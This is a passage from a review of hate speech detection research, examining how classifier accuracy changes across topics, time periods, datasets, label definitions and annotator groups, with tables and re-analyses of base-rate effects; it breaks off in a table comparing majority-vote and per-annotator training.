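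Macro-F1 over the whole test set was about 0.90, but BERT recognised only 26 per cent of the sexist tweets and 35 per cent of the racist ones. The overall score was still high because BERT recognised 94 per cent of the "abusive" tweets, which made up nearly three-quarters of the positive tweets. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko link the pattern to how the labels were defined. "Toxic" on Wikipedia meant rude or aggressive enough to make someone leave a discussion, which is closer to "abusive" than to sexism or racism.

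Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko sorted Wikipedia comments by topic, using a program that groups texts by the words that occur together. Of the 20 topics it found, 11 were specific to Wikipedia, such as editing, sources and copyright. These 11 topics covered 54 per cent of the comments but only 18 per cent of the toxic ones. When the researchers trained BERT on these comments alone, it flagged a large share of normal tweets as toxic. The harmless comments in that training set were mostly about running an encyclopedia, so BERT treated that topic as a sign of harmlessness and misjudged ordinary conversation about other things.

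They then removed the harmless Wikipedia-specific comments from the full training set:

| Test tweets | Accuracy, all training comments | Accuracy, harmless Wikipedia topics removed |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Hateful (Founta) | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sexist (Waseem and Hovy) | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Racist (Waseem and Hovy) | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Normal (Founta) | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Accuracy improved on every class. A change in the class shares alone would not do this, because adding harmless training comments made BERT better on normal tweets and worse on abusive ones, and removing them had the opposite effect. So the topics mattered, but the gains were five points or less, and BERT still missed 70 per cent of the sexist tweets.

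The cause of the remaining errors is less clear. Different definitions could explain them, but so could a lack of suitable texts, since the Wikipedia comments contain little abuse aimed at women or at racial and religious groups. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko changed the topics in the training data but did not relabel any comments under another definition, so they tested the effect of topic but not of definition. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments, with the classes balanced, made no difference.

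Removing every comment on the Wikipedia-specific topics, toxic or not, left the score on Wikipedia unchanged and slightly improved the score on tweets. A team building a dataset can sort texts by topic before labelling them, so it could drop such comments without paying to have them annotated.

### Five topics under one labelling rule

The effect of topic is easier to isolate when the platform, the annotators and the definition of hate speech stay the same. Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022), in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, collected 100,000 tweets in English and 100,000 in Turkish, posted in 2020 and 2021. Each set has 20,000 tweets on each of five topics: religion, gender, race, politics and sports. They searched for subject words such as "church", "lesbian", "refugee", "Trump" and "referee" rather than insults. Five people from a group of 20 students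 labelled each tweet as hate, offensive or normal. The team removed near-duplicates and limited the number of tweets per user, so the English set averages only 1.2 tweets per user.

Toraman and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, or a Turkish version of it, on 18,000 tweets about one topic and tested it on 2,000 tweets about another. They measured how much of the score survived with a recovery ratio:

recovery(S, T) = M(S, T) / M(T, T)

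M(S, T) is the weighted F1 of a model trained on topic S and tested on topic T. A model trained and tested on English gender tweets scored 0.799. A model trained on religion and tested on gender scored about 0.735, which is 92 per cent of that.

Recovery averaged 96 per cent in English and 92 per cent in Turkish, which correspond to average losses of about three and six points of weighted F1. The lowest recovery for any pair of topics was 89 per cent in English, when training on politics and testing on gender, and 84 per cent in Turkish, when training on sports and testing on politics. Training on gender worked well for every other English topic. Training on sports transferred worst in both languages, which Toraman and colleagues attribute to sports slang.

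BERT lost 18 points on average between Swamy and colleagues' datasets, so these much smaller losses suggest that a change of topic accounts for only a small part of the usual drop. But weighted F1 makes losses on hate speech look smaller, because hate makes up only 7 per cent of the English tweets. A program that labelled every English tweet "normal" would have a recovery ratio of about 64 per cent on average, and 75 per cent on race. If F1 on the hate class fell from 0.4 to zero, weighted F1 would drop by three points, about the average loss that Toraman and colleagues measured. Their English result therefore cannot rule out a severe loss on hate speech.

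The Turkish result is stronger evidence because 28 per cent of the Turkish tweets are hateful. If F1 on the hateful tweets fell from 0.5 to zero, weighted F1 would drop by 14 points, more than twice the average loss of six points. The share of hateful tweets also varies between Turkish topics, from 14 per cent for gender to 38 per cent for politics, so that loss is partly due to differences in base rate as well as topic.

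In a second experiment, Toraman and colleagues took the BERT model that Mathew and colleagues had fine-tuned on HateXplain, which uses the same three label names, and tested it on the new English tweets without further training. Its weighted F1 was 0.769, compared with 0.816 for BERT trained on the new tweets. That is a recovery ratio of 94 per cent, so the ratio can stay high even when the dataset and annotators change and the platform partly changes. Subtracting the topic loss in one study from the cross-dataset loss in another would therefore give a misleading figure for the effect of labels.

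Bourgeade and colleagues' results suggest that a change of collection lowers scores more than a change of topic alone. They trained models on two collections about race, the immigrant part of HatEval and the racism part of Waseem and Hovy's data, and tested them on tweets labelled for misogyny in the Evalita competition. Macro-F1 was between 0.36 and 0.42, compared with 0.67 to 0.73 for models trained on the Evalita tweets. A program that flagged nothing would get about 0.36. Within Toraman and colleagues' English data, by contrast, training on tweets about race gave 93 per cent of the score on gender that training on tweets about gender did.

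The different measures explain some of this contrast, but the design of the collections probably matters too. Toraman and colleagues' annotators looked for any kind of hate within each topic, and most tweets in every English topic were normal. A classifier trained on their sports tweets therefore gets thousands of harmless examples with the word "football", whereas in Waseem and Hovy's collection the word appears almost only in sexist tweets. If so, a new topic does limited harm by itself, and the larger losses come when a topic is associated with a label in one collection but not in the other. Toraman and colleagues did not test this directly. A direct test would vary the share of harmless tweets about the same topic in the training data.

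### Splitting the loss into parts

A more recent experiment tries to measure the parts of the loss with one model. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a multilingual BERT on OLID, which is in English, and tested it without adaptation on MLMA, a hate speech dataset with posts in English, French and Arabic. (This is a separate paper from the same group's comparison of shared and separate encoders.) They defined the loss on English MLMA as the dataset effect, since the language stays the same. The extra loss on French or Arabic was the language effect:

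dataset effect = score on OLID − score on English MLMA

language effect = score on English MLMA − score on French or Arabic MLMA

Macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID and 0.431 on English MLMA, so the dataset effect is 0.364. It was 0.366 on French and 0.254 on Arabic, so the language effects, measured against English MLMA, are 0.065 and 0.177. Ren and colleagues conclude that the loss comes mainly from differences in annotation standards.

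Their experiment shows that a change of dataset can greatly reduce performance even within one language. It cannot show that annotation standards were the reason, because the datasets differ in texts, labels and base rate at once. MLMA's makers searched for words about identity groups, so the texts differ from OLID's. The label mapping counted a post as "not offensive" only if annotators had marked it "normal" and nothing else, so a post marked only "fearful" became offensive. As a result, 88 per cent of the English MLMA test posts are offensive, compared with about a third of the tweets in OLID.

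The effect of the base rate can be estimated from the published scores. The model caught 68 per cent of the offensive tweets in the OLID test set. If a third of the test tweets were offensive, a macro-F1 of 0.795 implies that it also recognised about 90 per cent of the harmless ones. With the same two rates on a collection where 88.2 per cent of posts are offensive, the model would catch 599 of the 882 offensive posts in every 1,000 and recognise 106 of the 118 harmless ones. F1 would be 0.80 on the offensive class but only 0.42 on the harmless class, because the model would label 283 offensive posts as harmless, far more than the 106 posts it correctly labels that way. Macro-F1 would be 0.61.

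| Test set | Offensive share | Macro-F1 if only the base rate changed | Actual macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLID | about 33% | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| MLMA, English | 88% | 0.61 | 0.431 |
| MLMA, French | 80% | 0.68 | 0.366 |
| MLMA, Arabic | 73% | 0.72 | 0.254 |

By this estimate, the class shares alone could account for about half of the dataset effect, 0.18 of 0.364. The texts and labels together account for the rest. The subtraction also understates the language effect, because the French and Arabic test sets are more balanced than the English one and should have been easier to score well on. Correcting for this raises the language effect to about 0.14 for French and 0.29 for Arabic. These figures are rough because they assume that the effects add up and that the model's two recognition rates would otherwise have stayed the same.

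To separate the effect of different texts from the effect of different labels, researchers would have to match the share of offensive posts in the two datasets, then have the same annotators relabel posts from both under one definition. Without relabelled posts, researchers cannot tell whether the model misclassified an unfamiliar post or classified it correctly under a different definition.

Ren and colleagues also conclude that class balance matters more for transfer between languages than how closely related they are. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, reached a different conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on hate speech in each of 14 languages and tested every version on all 14. Base rate plays a smaller role in their data because hateful and other posts were about equally common in nearly all of the training and test sets.

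Transfer still varied widely. The model trained on English had a macro-F1 of 0.78 on French and 0.69 on German, while the one trained on Chinese scored 0.38 on Arabic. Of the factors Bokaei and colleagues measured, similarity between the languages best predicted transfer, ahead of overlap in time and differences in dataset size. But each language has its own dataset, with its own sources and annotators, so differences between languages are again mixed with differences between collections. Models trained on Arabic or Indonesian did better on Persian than the model trained on Persian, which had only about 2,000 training posts. Similarity, time and size did not explain all of the variation. Bokaei and colleagues suggest that shared cultural references may also affect transfer, but they have not tested this.

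## What happens as language and topics change over time

The posts a classifier has to label can change even if the platform and the labelling rule stay the same. Fine-tuning teaches it to recognise hate speech from the months when the training tweets were posted, but users keep coining words, changing what old words mean and reacting to the news. These changes can affect the texts, the correct labels or both.

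### New words, changed meanings and news events

New words change the tweets a classifier sees, but not the rule for labelling them. If people coin a slur after the training tweets were collected, annotators who know the word will still label it hate, but the classifier has no labelled example of it. Code words cause the same problem. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) describes users who misspell toxic words or replace them with harmless ones, such as "ducking" for the swear word, to get past moderation. It also reports that the accuracy of Davidson and colleagues' models fell from 90 to 76 per cent on newer posts. Age alone may not explain the drop, because the newer posts came from a different collection and the 90 per cent may be a score on tweets the models had trained on.

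When an old word gains a hostile meaning, both the texts and the correct labels change. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a kind of ham whose name became a political insult. "Look at the state of that gammon" was once a complaint about food and may now be an attack on a person, so the same text can need a different label. A classifier trained on old data tends to miss the insult. When a targeted group reclaims a slur, the classifier makes the opposite error and flags harmless posts.

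Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, compiled a lexicon of 19 English words that gained a hostile sense and kept a neutral one, including "curry", "pansy" and "snowflake". Their entry for "snowflake", based on Wiktionary, first defines it as a crystal of snow and a white-flowered plant. A quotation from 1996, "You are not a beautiful and unique snowflake", uses the word for people who think they are special. By 2019 it also meant someone who takes offence too easily. The word occurs 10,836 times in an archive of American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and 1,923 times in about 52 million online posts from 2001 to 2024. These counts combine all senses, so they don't show how often the modern posts use it as an insult.

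The insult is usually offensive language rather than hate speech, because it mocks a temperament. "Curry" as a slur for South Asians is hate speech, and it poses the same difficulty for a classifier, which must use context to tell the slur from the dish. All 19 words moved from neutral to hostile. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, since newspapers rarely printed slurs and their archive thus contains little evidence of words that lost their hostility.

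News events mainly change what people post about, by introducing new people, places and targets. The correct label for any given post usually stays the same. But an event can also change how hostile a word is, as the coronavirus pandemic did with some terms for Asian people, and it can change the share of posts that are hateful.

### Italian tweets about immigration, month by month

In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) tested how time affects hate speech detection in Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. They fine-tuned AlBERTo, a version of BERT pretrained on Italian tweets, on 11,009 tweets from 2015 to 2017. They then tested it on six monthly samples of about 2,000 tweets each, from September 2018 to February 2019, and averaged the scores over five runs.

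The last column of the table is an estimate of what F1 on the hate class would have been if only the share of hateful tweets had changed after September.

| Test month | Hateful share | Macro-F1 | F1, hate class | F1, hate class, if only the share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 32.5% | 0.680 | 0.557 | – |
| October 2018 | 17.1% | 0.674 | 0.503 | 0.45 |
| November 2018 | 15.8% | 0.642 | 0.448 | 0.44 |
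| December 2018 | 15.9% | 0.628 | 0.445 | 0.44 |
| January 2019 | 9.8% | 0.610 | 0.360 | 0.34 |
| February 2019 | 8.6% | 0.587 | 0.330 | 0.32 |

F1 on the hate class fell by 23 points in five months. A support vector machine with the same training data lost 28 points, from 0.540 to 0.256, so pretraining on tweets offered only slight protection. Florio and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to changing topics and language. To find the new topics, they divided each word's relative frequency in a test month by its relative frequency in the training tweets:

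weirdness(w) = (w_s / t_s) / (w_g / t_g)

Here w_s and w_g are the counts of the word in the test month and in the training tweets, and t_s and t_g are the total word counts. A high value means that a word has suddenly become common. In January 2019 the top words referred to the Sea-Watch, a rescue ship that the Italian government had refused to let into port. In November and December they included words from a debate about the Global Compact for Migration. Among the hateful tweets, verbs about drug dealing were typical of November and verbs about killing of December.

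The topics clearly changed, but the scores don't show that this harmed the classifier. In September it caught 53.5 per cent of the hateful tweets and, judging by its precision of 0.60, wrongly flagged about 17 per cent of the harmless ones. If those two rates had stayed the same, the falling share of hateful tweets alone would have lowered F1 to 0.32 by February, and the actual score was 0.33. In every month F1 was at least as high as the score estimated in this way, so there is no sign that the classifier got worse at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones during the test period. It may have got worse before then, because the tests began months after the last training tweets.

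The falling share may partly reflect a change in annotation. The same group of annotators labelled the tweets from every month, but Florio and colleagues suspect that they judged the 2019 tweets inconsistently because their guidelines used older examples. Twitter's interface also cut the training tweets at 140 characters but supplied the test tweets in full, and the average length rose from 24 to 38 words. Retraining on recent months raised February's macro-F1 to 0.68, partly because the classifier then flagged 13 per cent of the tweets instead of 28.

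### Old and recent training tweets compared on the same test

A cleaner experiment keeps the test tweets fixed and changes only the age of the training tweets. Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024) did this in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, using 4,372 of Waseem and Hovy's tweets. The older tweets ran from September 2013 to 3 March 2015, and the test tweets from 4 to 14 March 2015. The researchers fine-tuned each of ten encoders twice, once on older tweets only and once on an equally large set that included tweets from the test period. They divided the test tweets into four parts so that no encoder was tested on a tweet it had trained on.

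Accuracy was 4.5 points lower on average with only the older tweets, the largest loss among the five tasks studied. There was almost no loss in sentiment classification, where the answer is usually clear from the wording without any knowledge of current events.

Part of the loss arose because the training sets that included recent tweets also had a higher proportion of hate. After Ushio and Camacho-Collados equalised the proportions, the average relative gain from recent tweets fell from 5.2 to 3.1 per cent, and two of the ten encoders did slightly worse with recent tweets. The remaining gain may not all be due to time, because the mixed training sets could include other tweets by the accounts in the test set. In Waseem and Hovy's data, a classifier can benefit a great deal from recognising an author.

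Training on recent tweets corrected errors that also suggest a very local kind of change. Without recent tweets, all ten encoders misclassified some insults aimed at Kat and Andre, contestants on the cooking show behind "#MKR". After training on recent tweets, they classified these insults correctly in every run. The test period began the day after the older tweets ended, so English had hardly changed, although events on the show had.

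### Whether newer encoders lose less

Loureiro and colleagues update their TimeLMs encoders with new tweets every three months. They measured how well each version fits new language with pseudo-perplexity, which is calculated by hiding each token in turn and checking how much probability the model gives it. Lower scores are better. The score typically worsened by almost 10 per cent within a year of a model's last update. The version updated to early 2020 scored 13.7 per cent worse on tweets from late 2021 than on tweets from the last quarter it was trained on. Each quarterly update recovered some of the loss.

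A model that fits new tweets better does not necessarily detect hate better. On an older benchmark's hate task, which uses the HatEval data, the 2019 version of the model had a macro-F1 of 58.1 and the 2021 version 55.1. The benchmark's tweets date from 2018 or earlier, so these scores don't measure performance on new posts.

Ushio and Camacho-Collados tested the idea more directly on three other tasks. In two of them, encoders whose pretraining text covered the test period gained about as much from recent labelled tweets as encoders whose text ended earlier. The gains were 3.5 per cent for the first group against 3.8 for the second in finding names, and 2.1 against 1.9 in identifying who or what a name refers to. In classifying topics, the first group gained more, 2.0 against 0.6. They could not make this comparison for hate speech, because the pretraining text of all ten encoders extended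 past March 2015. All ten still did better with recent labels, at least before the class shares were equalised, so pretraining on text from the period does not by itself prevent the loss. An encoder may have been pretrained on recent text about Kat without being trained on any labelled examples of people attacking her.

No experiment in either paper fine-tunes an old and a new encoder on the same labels and tests both on hateful tweets written after the old encoder's pretraining. Without that test, there is no good evidence that updated encoders lose less accuracy on hate speech over time.

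### Twenty language models on six years of posts

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested whether a model's score on a fixed benchmark predicts how well it handles changing language. They evaluated 20 models without further training. Eleven were open instruction-following models (four sizes of FLAN-T5, three of FLAN-Alpaca and four of mT0), and four were versions of RoBERTa fine-tuned on successive rounds of Dynabench. The others were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek LLM and two moderation services, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. All are now at least two years old. The prompted models had to say whether a text was "respectful" or "toxic", which is a broader question than whether it is hate speech.

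Their first experiment used 3,000 English Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset, written between 2017 and 2022. They calculated macro-F1 for each year and averaged the years:

time-sensitive macro-F1 = (1/T) Σₜ F1ₜ

GPT-4o had the highest macro-F1 averaged across years, 0.708, but its yearly score fell from 0.75 in 2017 to 0.67 in 2022. Most models got worse at detecting hateful posts and better at recognising harmless ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely on older associations between words and hate.

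A simpler explanation is that hateful posts made up a smaller share of the later data. The smallest FLAN-T5 never correctly identified a hateful post. If it labelled every post harmless, its F1 on harmless posts implies that about half of the posts were hateful in 2017 and 29 per cent in 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60 over those years, but it would have fallen to about 0.63 even if the model had kept catching hateful posts and wrongly flagging harmless ones at its 2017 rates. GPT-4o's training data also extended to October 2023, so it had probably encountered most of the new vocabulary in these posts.

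The second experiment tested new words with 341 pairs of Reddit sentences. The sentences in each pair differ in one word, which the second replaces with a word or sense that appeared between 2020 and 2023, such as "long covid", "doomscrolling" or "ice" for a petrol car. The meaning stays the same, so the verdict should too. Two rates measure failure:

- the label flip rate, the share of pairs in which the model changes its verdict
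- the hallucination rate, the share in which the model answers the original sentence properly but gives no usable answer to the new one

Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10 per cent of pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4 per cent, and Perspective API, which had the best macro-F1 (0.71), in 2.9 per cent. Four models never changed their label, but three of them gave every sentence the same label and the fourth, DeepSeek LLM, rarely gave a usable answer. The replacements are mostly ordinary words, so the experiment tests whether unfamiliar language changes a model's label, not whether the model recognises a new slur. It also has no pairs that swap one familiar word for another, which would show how often the label changes even without unfamiliar language.

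Di Bonaventura and colleagues then compared the models' rankings in these experiments with those on four fixed benchmarks, HateXplain, HateCheck, Dynabench and the Implicit Hate Corpus. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They report correlations between −0.28 and −0.15 for the first experiment and between −0.31 and 0.19 for the second, and conclude that fixed benchmarks do not reliably predict performance over time. Every 90 per cent confidence interval includes zero, so the reported figures show no clear relationship in either direction.

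In the paper's own tables, though, models that did well on a fixed benchmark also tended to do well in the time-based tests. Ranking the 20 models by macro-F1 gives correlations of 0.66 to 0.75 between the benchmarks and the first experiment, and 0.57 to 0.68 between the benchmarks and the second. The correlations reported in the paper are probably wrong, because the same calculation gives 0.93 between HateCheck and Dynabench, while the paper reports 0.39.

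The three RoBERTa versions from later Dynabench rounds took the top three places on HateCheck but came ninth to eleventh on the Reddit posts. The best of them fell from a macro-F1 of 0.95 to 0.59. A benchmark can rank most models in roughly the right order and still greatly overstate how well one of them will do.

### Datasets that lose their tweets

Datasets published only as tweet IDs also shrink over time as users delete tweets and Twitter suspends accounts. In late 2018, Arango and colleagues could recover 14,949 of Waseem and Hovy's roughly 16,000 tweets. In a 2023 study, Antypas and Camacho-Collados lost about 10,000 tweets across three datasets.

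Studies that name Waseem and Hovy's dataset have therefore used very different sets of tweets. The original had 16,914, and later studies worked with 14,949, 9,523, 4,372 and 1,924. Besides losing deleted tweets, the smallest version, from Antypas and Camacho-Collados, leaves out near-duplicates and tweets that appear in another of their datasets. The 9,523-tweet version comes from a 2026 study, later than the two smaller ones, so some researchers may be working from saved copies.

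The losses are also uneven across classes. So few accounts wrote the racist tweets that a handful of suspensions could remove nearly all of them. The 1,924-tweet version contains only nine racist tweets, and 78 per cent of its tweets are hateful, compared with 32 per cent in the original.

A change in the share of hateful tweets can by itself change a classifier's score. For example, a classifier that catches 70 per cent of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones has a hate-class F1 of 0.73 and a macro-F1 of 0.81 on a collection that is 32 per cent hateful. On one that is 78 per cent hateful, its hate-class F1 rises to 0.81 and its macro-F1 falls to 0.71. A newer paper could therefore report a gain or a loss with the same classifier, depending on the metric. Scores from different versions of a dataset can't be compared directly, and a fair comparison requires rerunning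 the older classifier on the version the newer paper used.

Publishing the full text, as Davidson and colleagues did, avoids the losses but also preserves tweets that users chose to delete. Text published without IDs often lacks dates too. None of the four fixed benchmarks that Di Bonaventura and colleagues used includes dates, so researchers cannot split these datasets by time to test how well a classifier works on later text.

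## What happens when the labels are assigned differently

Unlike new topics or words, a change in annotation alters which label counts as correct for the same post. One tweet in Davidson and colleagues' dataset begins "according to you my place is in kitchen" and ends with the writer going to take out the trash. Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, who had the tweet relabelled for *Harmful Language Datasets* (2023), think a woman may have written it to mock sexism. Their crowdworkers disagreed about whether it was toxic, so whether a classifier is correct to call it harmless depends on which annotators' labels are used.

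A tweet's label depends on how the dataset's makers define hate speech, whom they ask to label the tweets and how they combine the votes. It also changes when a later researcher maps the dataset's categories onto those of another dataset.

### The written definition

Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, only 41 came with a new definition, while 71 used one from earlier work and 23 had none.

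*DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2025) compares the definitions behind six datasets on which groups can be targets, whether these include dominant groups such as men or white people, whether slurs and stereotypes count, and what the post has to incite. HateXplain's definition includes men and white people as possible targets, while the definition for DGHS, a collection of 41,255 posts written to be hard for classifiers, excludes them. "White men are trash" is therefore hate speech under the first definition but not the second, so a classifier that gives it a single label must be wrong under one of them.

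Khurana and colleagues also tested whether models follow the definition of the dataset they were trained on. They fine-tuned two pretrained models on each dataset and ran them on HateCheck, a set of 2,968 short and deliberately clear test sentences, with some additions of their own. Most models did not follow the definition well. Those trained on HateXplain missed most of the hateful sentences, including ones about groups that the definition names. Those trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets did badly on racism and sexism, the two subjects of that dataset. Only 64 of its training tweets contain the word "black", and only 11 of those are labeled "racist". Models trained on DGHS flagged attacks on white people, which its definition excludes. Many training posts with the word "white" claim white superiority, and about two-thirds of the posts with that word are labeled as hate, so the models may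 have learned to associate the word with hate.

Similar definitions did not lead to better transfer either. The definitions of hate speech used for DGHS and for Waseem and Hovy's dataset match on all nine points that Khurana and colleagues compared. Models trained on DGHS recognised 67 per cent of the hateful tweets in Waseem and Hovy's test data, but models trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets recognised only 7 per cent of the hateful posts in DGHS. These figures ignore false alarms, so they favour models that flag many posts, as models trained on DGHS probably do because more than half of its posts are hateful. Even so, a researcher can learn little from a dataset's definition of hate speech about how a classifier trained on it will behave.

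These tests, like Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's, change the texts along with the definition. Korre and colleagues kept the texts the same and collected new labels for 1,000 posts. They drew 250 from each of four sources: Davidson and colleagues' data on hate speech, the same team's data on offensive language, TRAC-1, a Facebook collection about aggression, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Half the posts from each source were positive under the original labels.

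Crowdworkers judged the posts under five definitions. Four came from earlier work and covered "toxic", "abusive", "offensive" and "hate speech". The hate speech definition was Davidson and colleagues' own. Under the fifth definition, crowdworkers judged whether a post was any of the four. The instructions were otherwise the same. Korre and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on other posts from each source, using the original labels, and measured its accuracy against both the original and the new labels.

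| Labels used for scoring | BERT trained and tested on Davidson's hate speech data | BERT trained on Davidson's offensive language data, tested on Facebook posts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Toxic | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Hate speech | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Offensive | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Abusive | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Any of the four | 0.76 | 0.84 |

In the first column, accuracy fell by 18 points when new annotators applied the dataset's own definition. The definition and the source of the tweets were the same, so the loss comes from how the two groups of annotators applied the definition. In the second column, the classifier seems to transfer badly to Facebook posts under the original labels, but it scores 21 points higher when the annotators look for any kind of harmful language. Much of the apparent failure came from a mismatch between "offensive" and "aggressive", which a researcher with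 only the original labels would have blamed on the classifier.

The new labels are not a reliable standard, however, because agreement was low and varied from batch to batch. The "toxic" and combined categories gave the most consistent results, but even their Krippendorff's alpha stayed below 0.5. Annotators judged the tweets from the hate speech data more consistently for toxicity than for hate speech. The classifier's accuracy on the Facebook posts also differs by 27 points between "toxic" and "offensive", which have similar definitions, and this suggests a good deal of noise. Korre and colleagues conclude that broad definitions are easier for both people and models to apply. That helps a researcher who wants stable labels, but a platform that bans hate speech and allows swearing can't use the broad category.

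### The annotators

Giving annotators a definition does not make them agree. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) cites an experiment by Ross and colleagues in which annotators who saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct moved their opinions partly towards it, but agreement was still low, with an alpha of 0.29. Professional moderators agree more, but far from completely. In another study the paper cites, two moderators who judged the same comments had a kappa of 0.46. The paper's own survey of 170 people linked judgements of hate speech to the annotator's age and personality.

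The share of tweets labeled hateful in a dataset also depends partly on the annotators' expertise. In 2016, Zeerak Waseem had feminist and anti-racism activists label tweets from the Waseem and Hovy collection, including 2,876 that already had labels, and compared their labels with crowdworkers' labels. The crowdworkers were more likely to call a tweet hate speech, and classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better.

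The best-documented effect of annotators concerns African American English, a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used a program to estimate, from a tweet's words, how likely it was to be in this dialect. In Davidson and colleagues' data, this estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" and almost none (−0.06) with "hate speech". In Founta and colleagues' data, the correlation was 0.35 with "abusive" and 0.14 with "hateful".

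A classifier trained on the Davidson data learned this association. Among held-out tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, it wrongly called 46.3 per cent of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in white-aligned English, meaning wording typical of white Americans. Yet it was more accurate on African American English (94.3 per cent) than on white-aligned English (87.5 per cent). This is possible because annotators had labelled nearly all the African American English test tweets offensive. The classifier misclassified only 5.7 per cent of the African American English tweets, so at most about 12 per cent of them (5.7/46.3) can have lacked the "offensive" label. A classifier can therefore treat the dialect itself as offensive and lose little accuracy on such data.

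Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same pattern more widely. They trained a logistic regression on each of five Twitter datasets, then ran each classifier on samples from two groups of tweets. One group had 1.1 million tweets by users whose language resembles that of mostly Black neighbourhoods, and the other had 14.5 million by users whose language resembles that of mostly white neighbourhoods. The table gives the share of tweets each classifier put in a given category.

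| Training data | Category | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues, 2017 | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Founta and colleagues | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexist | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem, 2016 | Sexist | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Golbeck and colleagues | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |

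The classifier trained on Waseem's 2016 data, which activists labelled, flagged far fewer tweets as sexist than the one trained on Waseem and Hovy's data. But it still flagged black-aligned tweets about twice as often as white-aligned ones, so having activists label the data did not remove the gap. The Waseem and Hovy classifier, by contrast, labelled white-aligned tweets as racist slightly more often than black-aligned ones, though it did so for well under 1 per cent of either group.

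Nobody had labelled these millions of tweets, so the table does not show how many of the flags were wrong. Some of the difference reflects vocabulary. One common insult for women appears in 1.7 per cent of black-aligned tweets and 0.5 per cent of white-aligned ones. When Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber compared only tweets containing the same keyword, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear. The lexicon searches used to collect some of the datasets may also have contributed.

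Sap and colleagues tested directly how annotators affect the labels. They paid crowdworkers, about three-quarters of them white, to rate 1,351 tweets, and collected five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw its estimated dialect, and a third received a prompt to consider the author's likely race. Workers judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone in 42.5 per cent of ratings in the first group, 33.1 per cent in the second and 30.1 per cent in the third. A program had estimated the dialect from the words alone, so the dialect note contained nothing that a reader familiar with the dialect would have missed, but it changed how the annotators read the tweets.

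*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators' beliefs affected how they rated posts in African American English, but their race did not, contrary to the study's hypothesis. According to a later review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Recruiting annotators from more groups may therefore help less than checking how each one labels.

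*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, warns that telling annotators about dialect can reinforce their prejudices instead of correcting them. It also describes a different remedy, in which a language model rewrites a tweet from African American English into white-aligned English. If the rewritten tweet counts as non-toxic, the original gets the same label. This assumes that rewriting preserves the tone.

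The association persists in widely used models. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a popular open toxicity model scored text in African American English 1.8 times as high, on average, as text in Standard American English. Other in-group language can also score too high. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2021 study in which a toxicity-scoring service rated a significant number of prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

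### Three votes, one label

Most dataset makers keep only the majority label for each tweet. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied how this affects HateXplain, where three annotators labelled each post "hate", "offensive" or "normal". The annotators disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the training posts and on 950 test posts. In 405 of those test posts (42.6 per cent), all three found the post objectionable but split between "hate" and "offensive". In the other 57.4 per cent, at least one annotator chose "normal", so they disagreed about whether the post was objectionable at all.

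Muhumuza and colleagues argue that annotators disagree over "hate" and "offensive" more because their thresholds differ than because they read carelessly. HateXplain's annotators also marked the words that led them to a label. In 58 per cent of the pairs who chose different labels, at least half of the words marked by either annotator were marked by both. Some pairs marked exactly the same words and still chose different labels. This is good evidence against careless reading, although three votes per post are too few to distinguish a considered minority view from a slip.

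They then trained BERT in three ways. The first version used the majority label. The second used the proportion of votes for each label, so two votes for "hate" and one for "offensive" became 0.67 and 0.33. The third gave each of 106 annotators a separate output layer on a shared encoder and averaged the predictions. The researchers scored all three against the majority label.

| Measure | Majority label | Vote proportions | One output layer per annotator |
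|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, undisputed posts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
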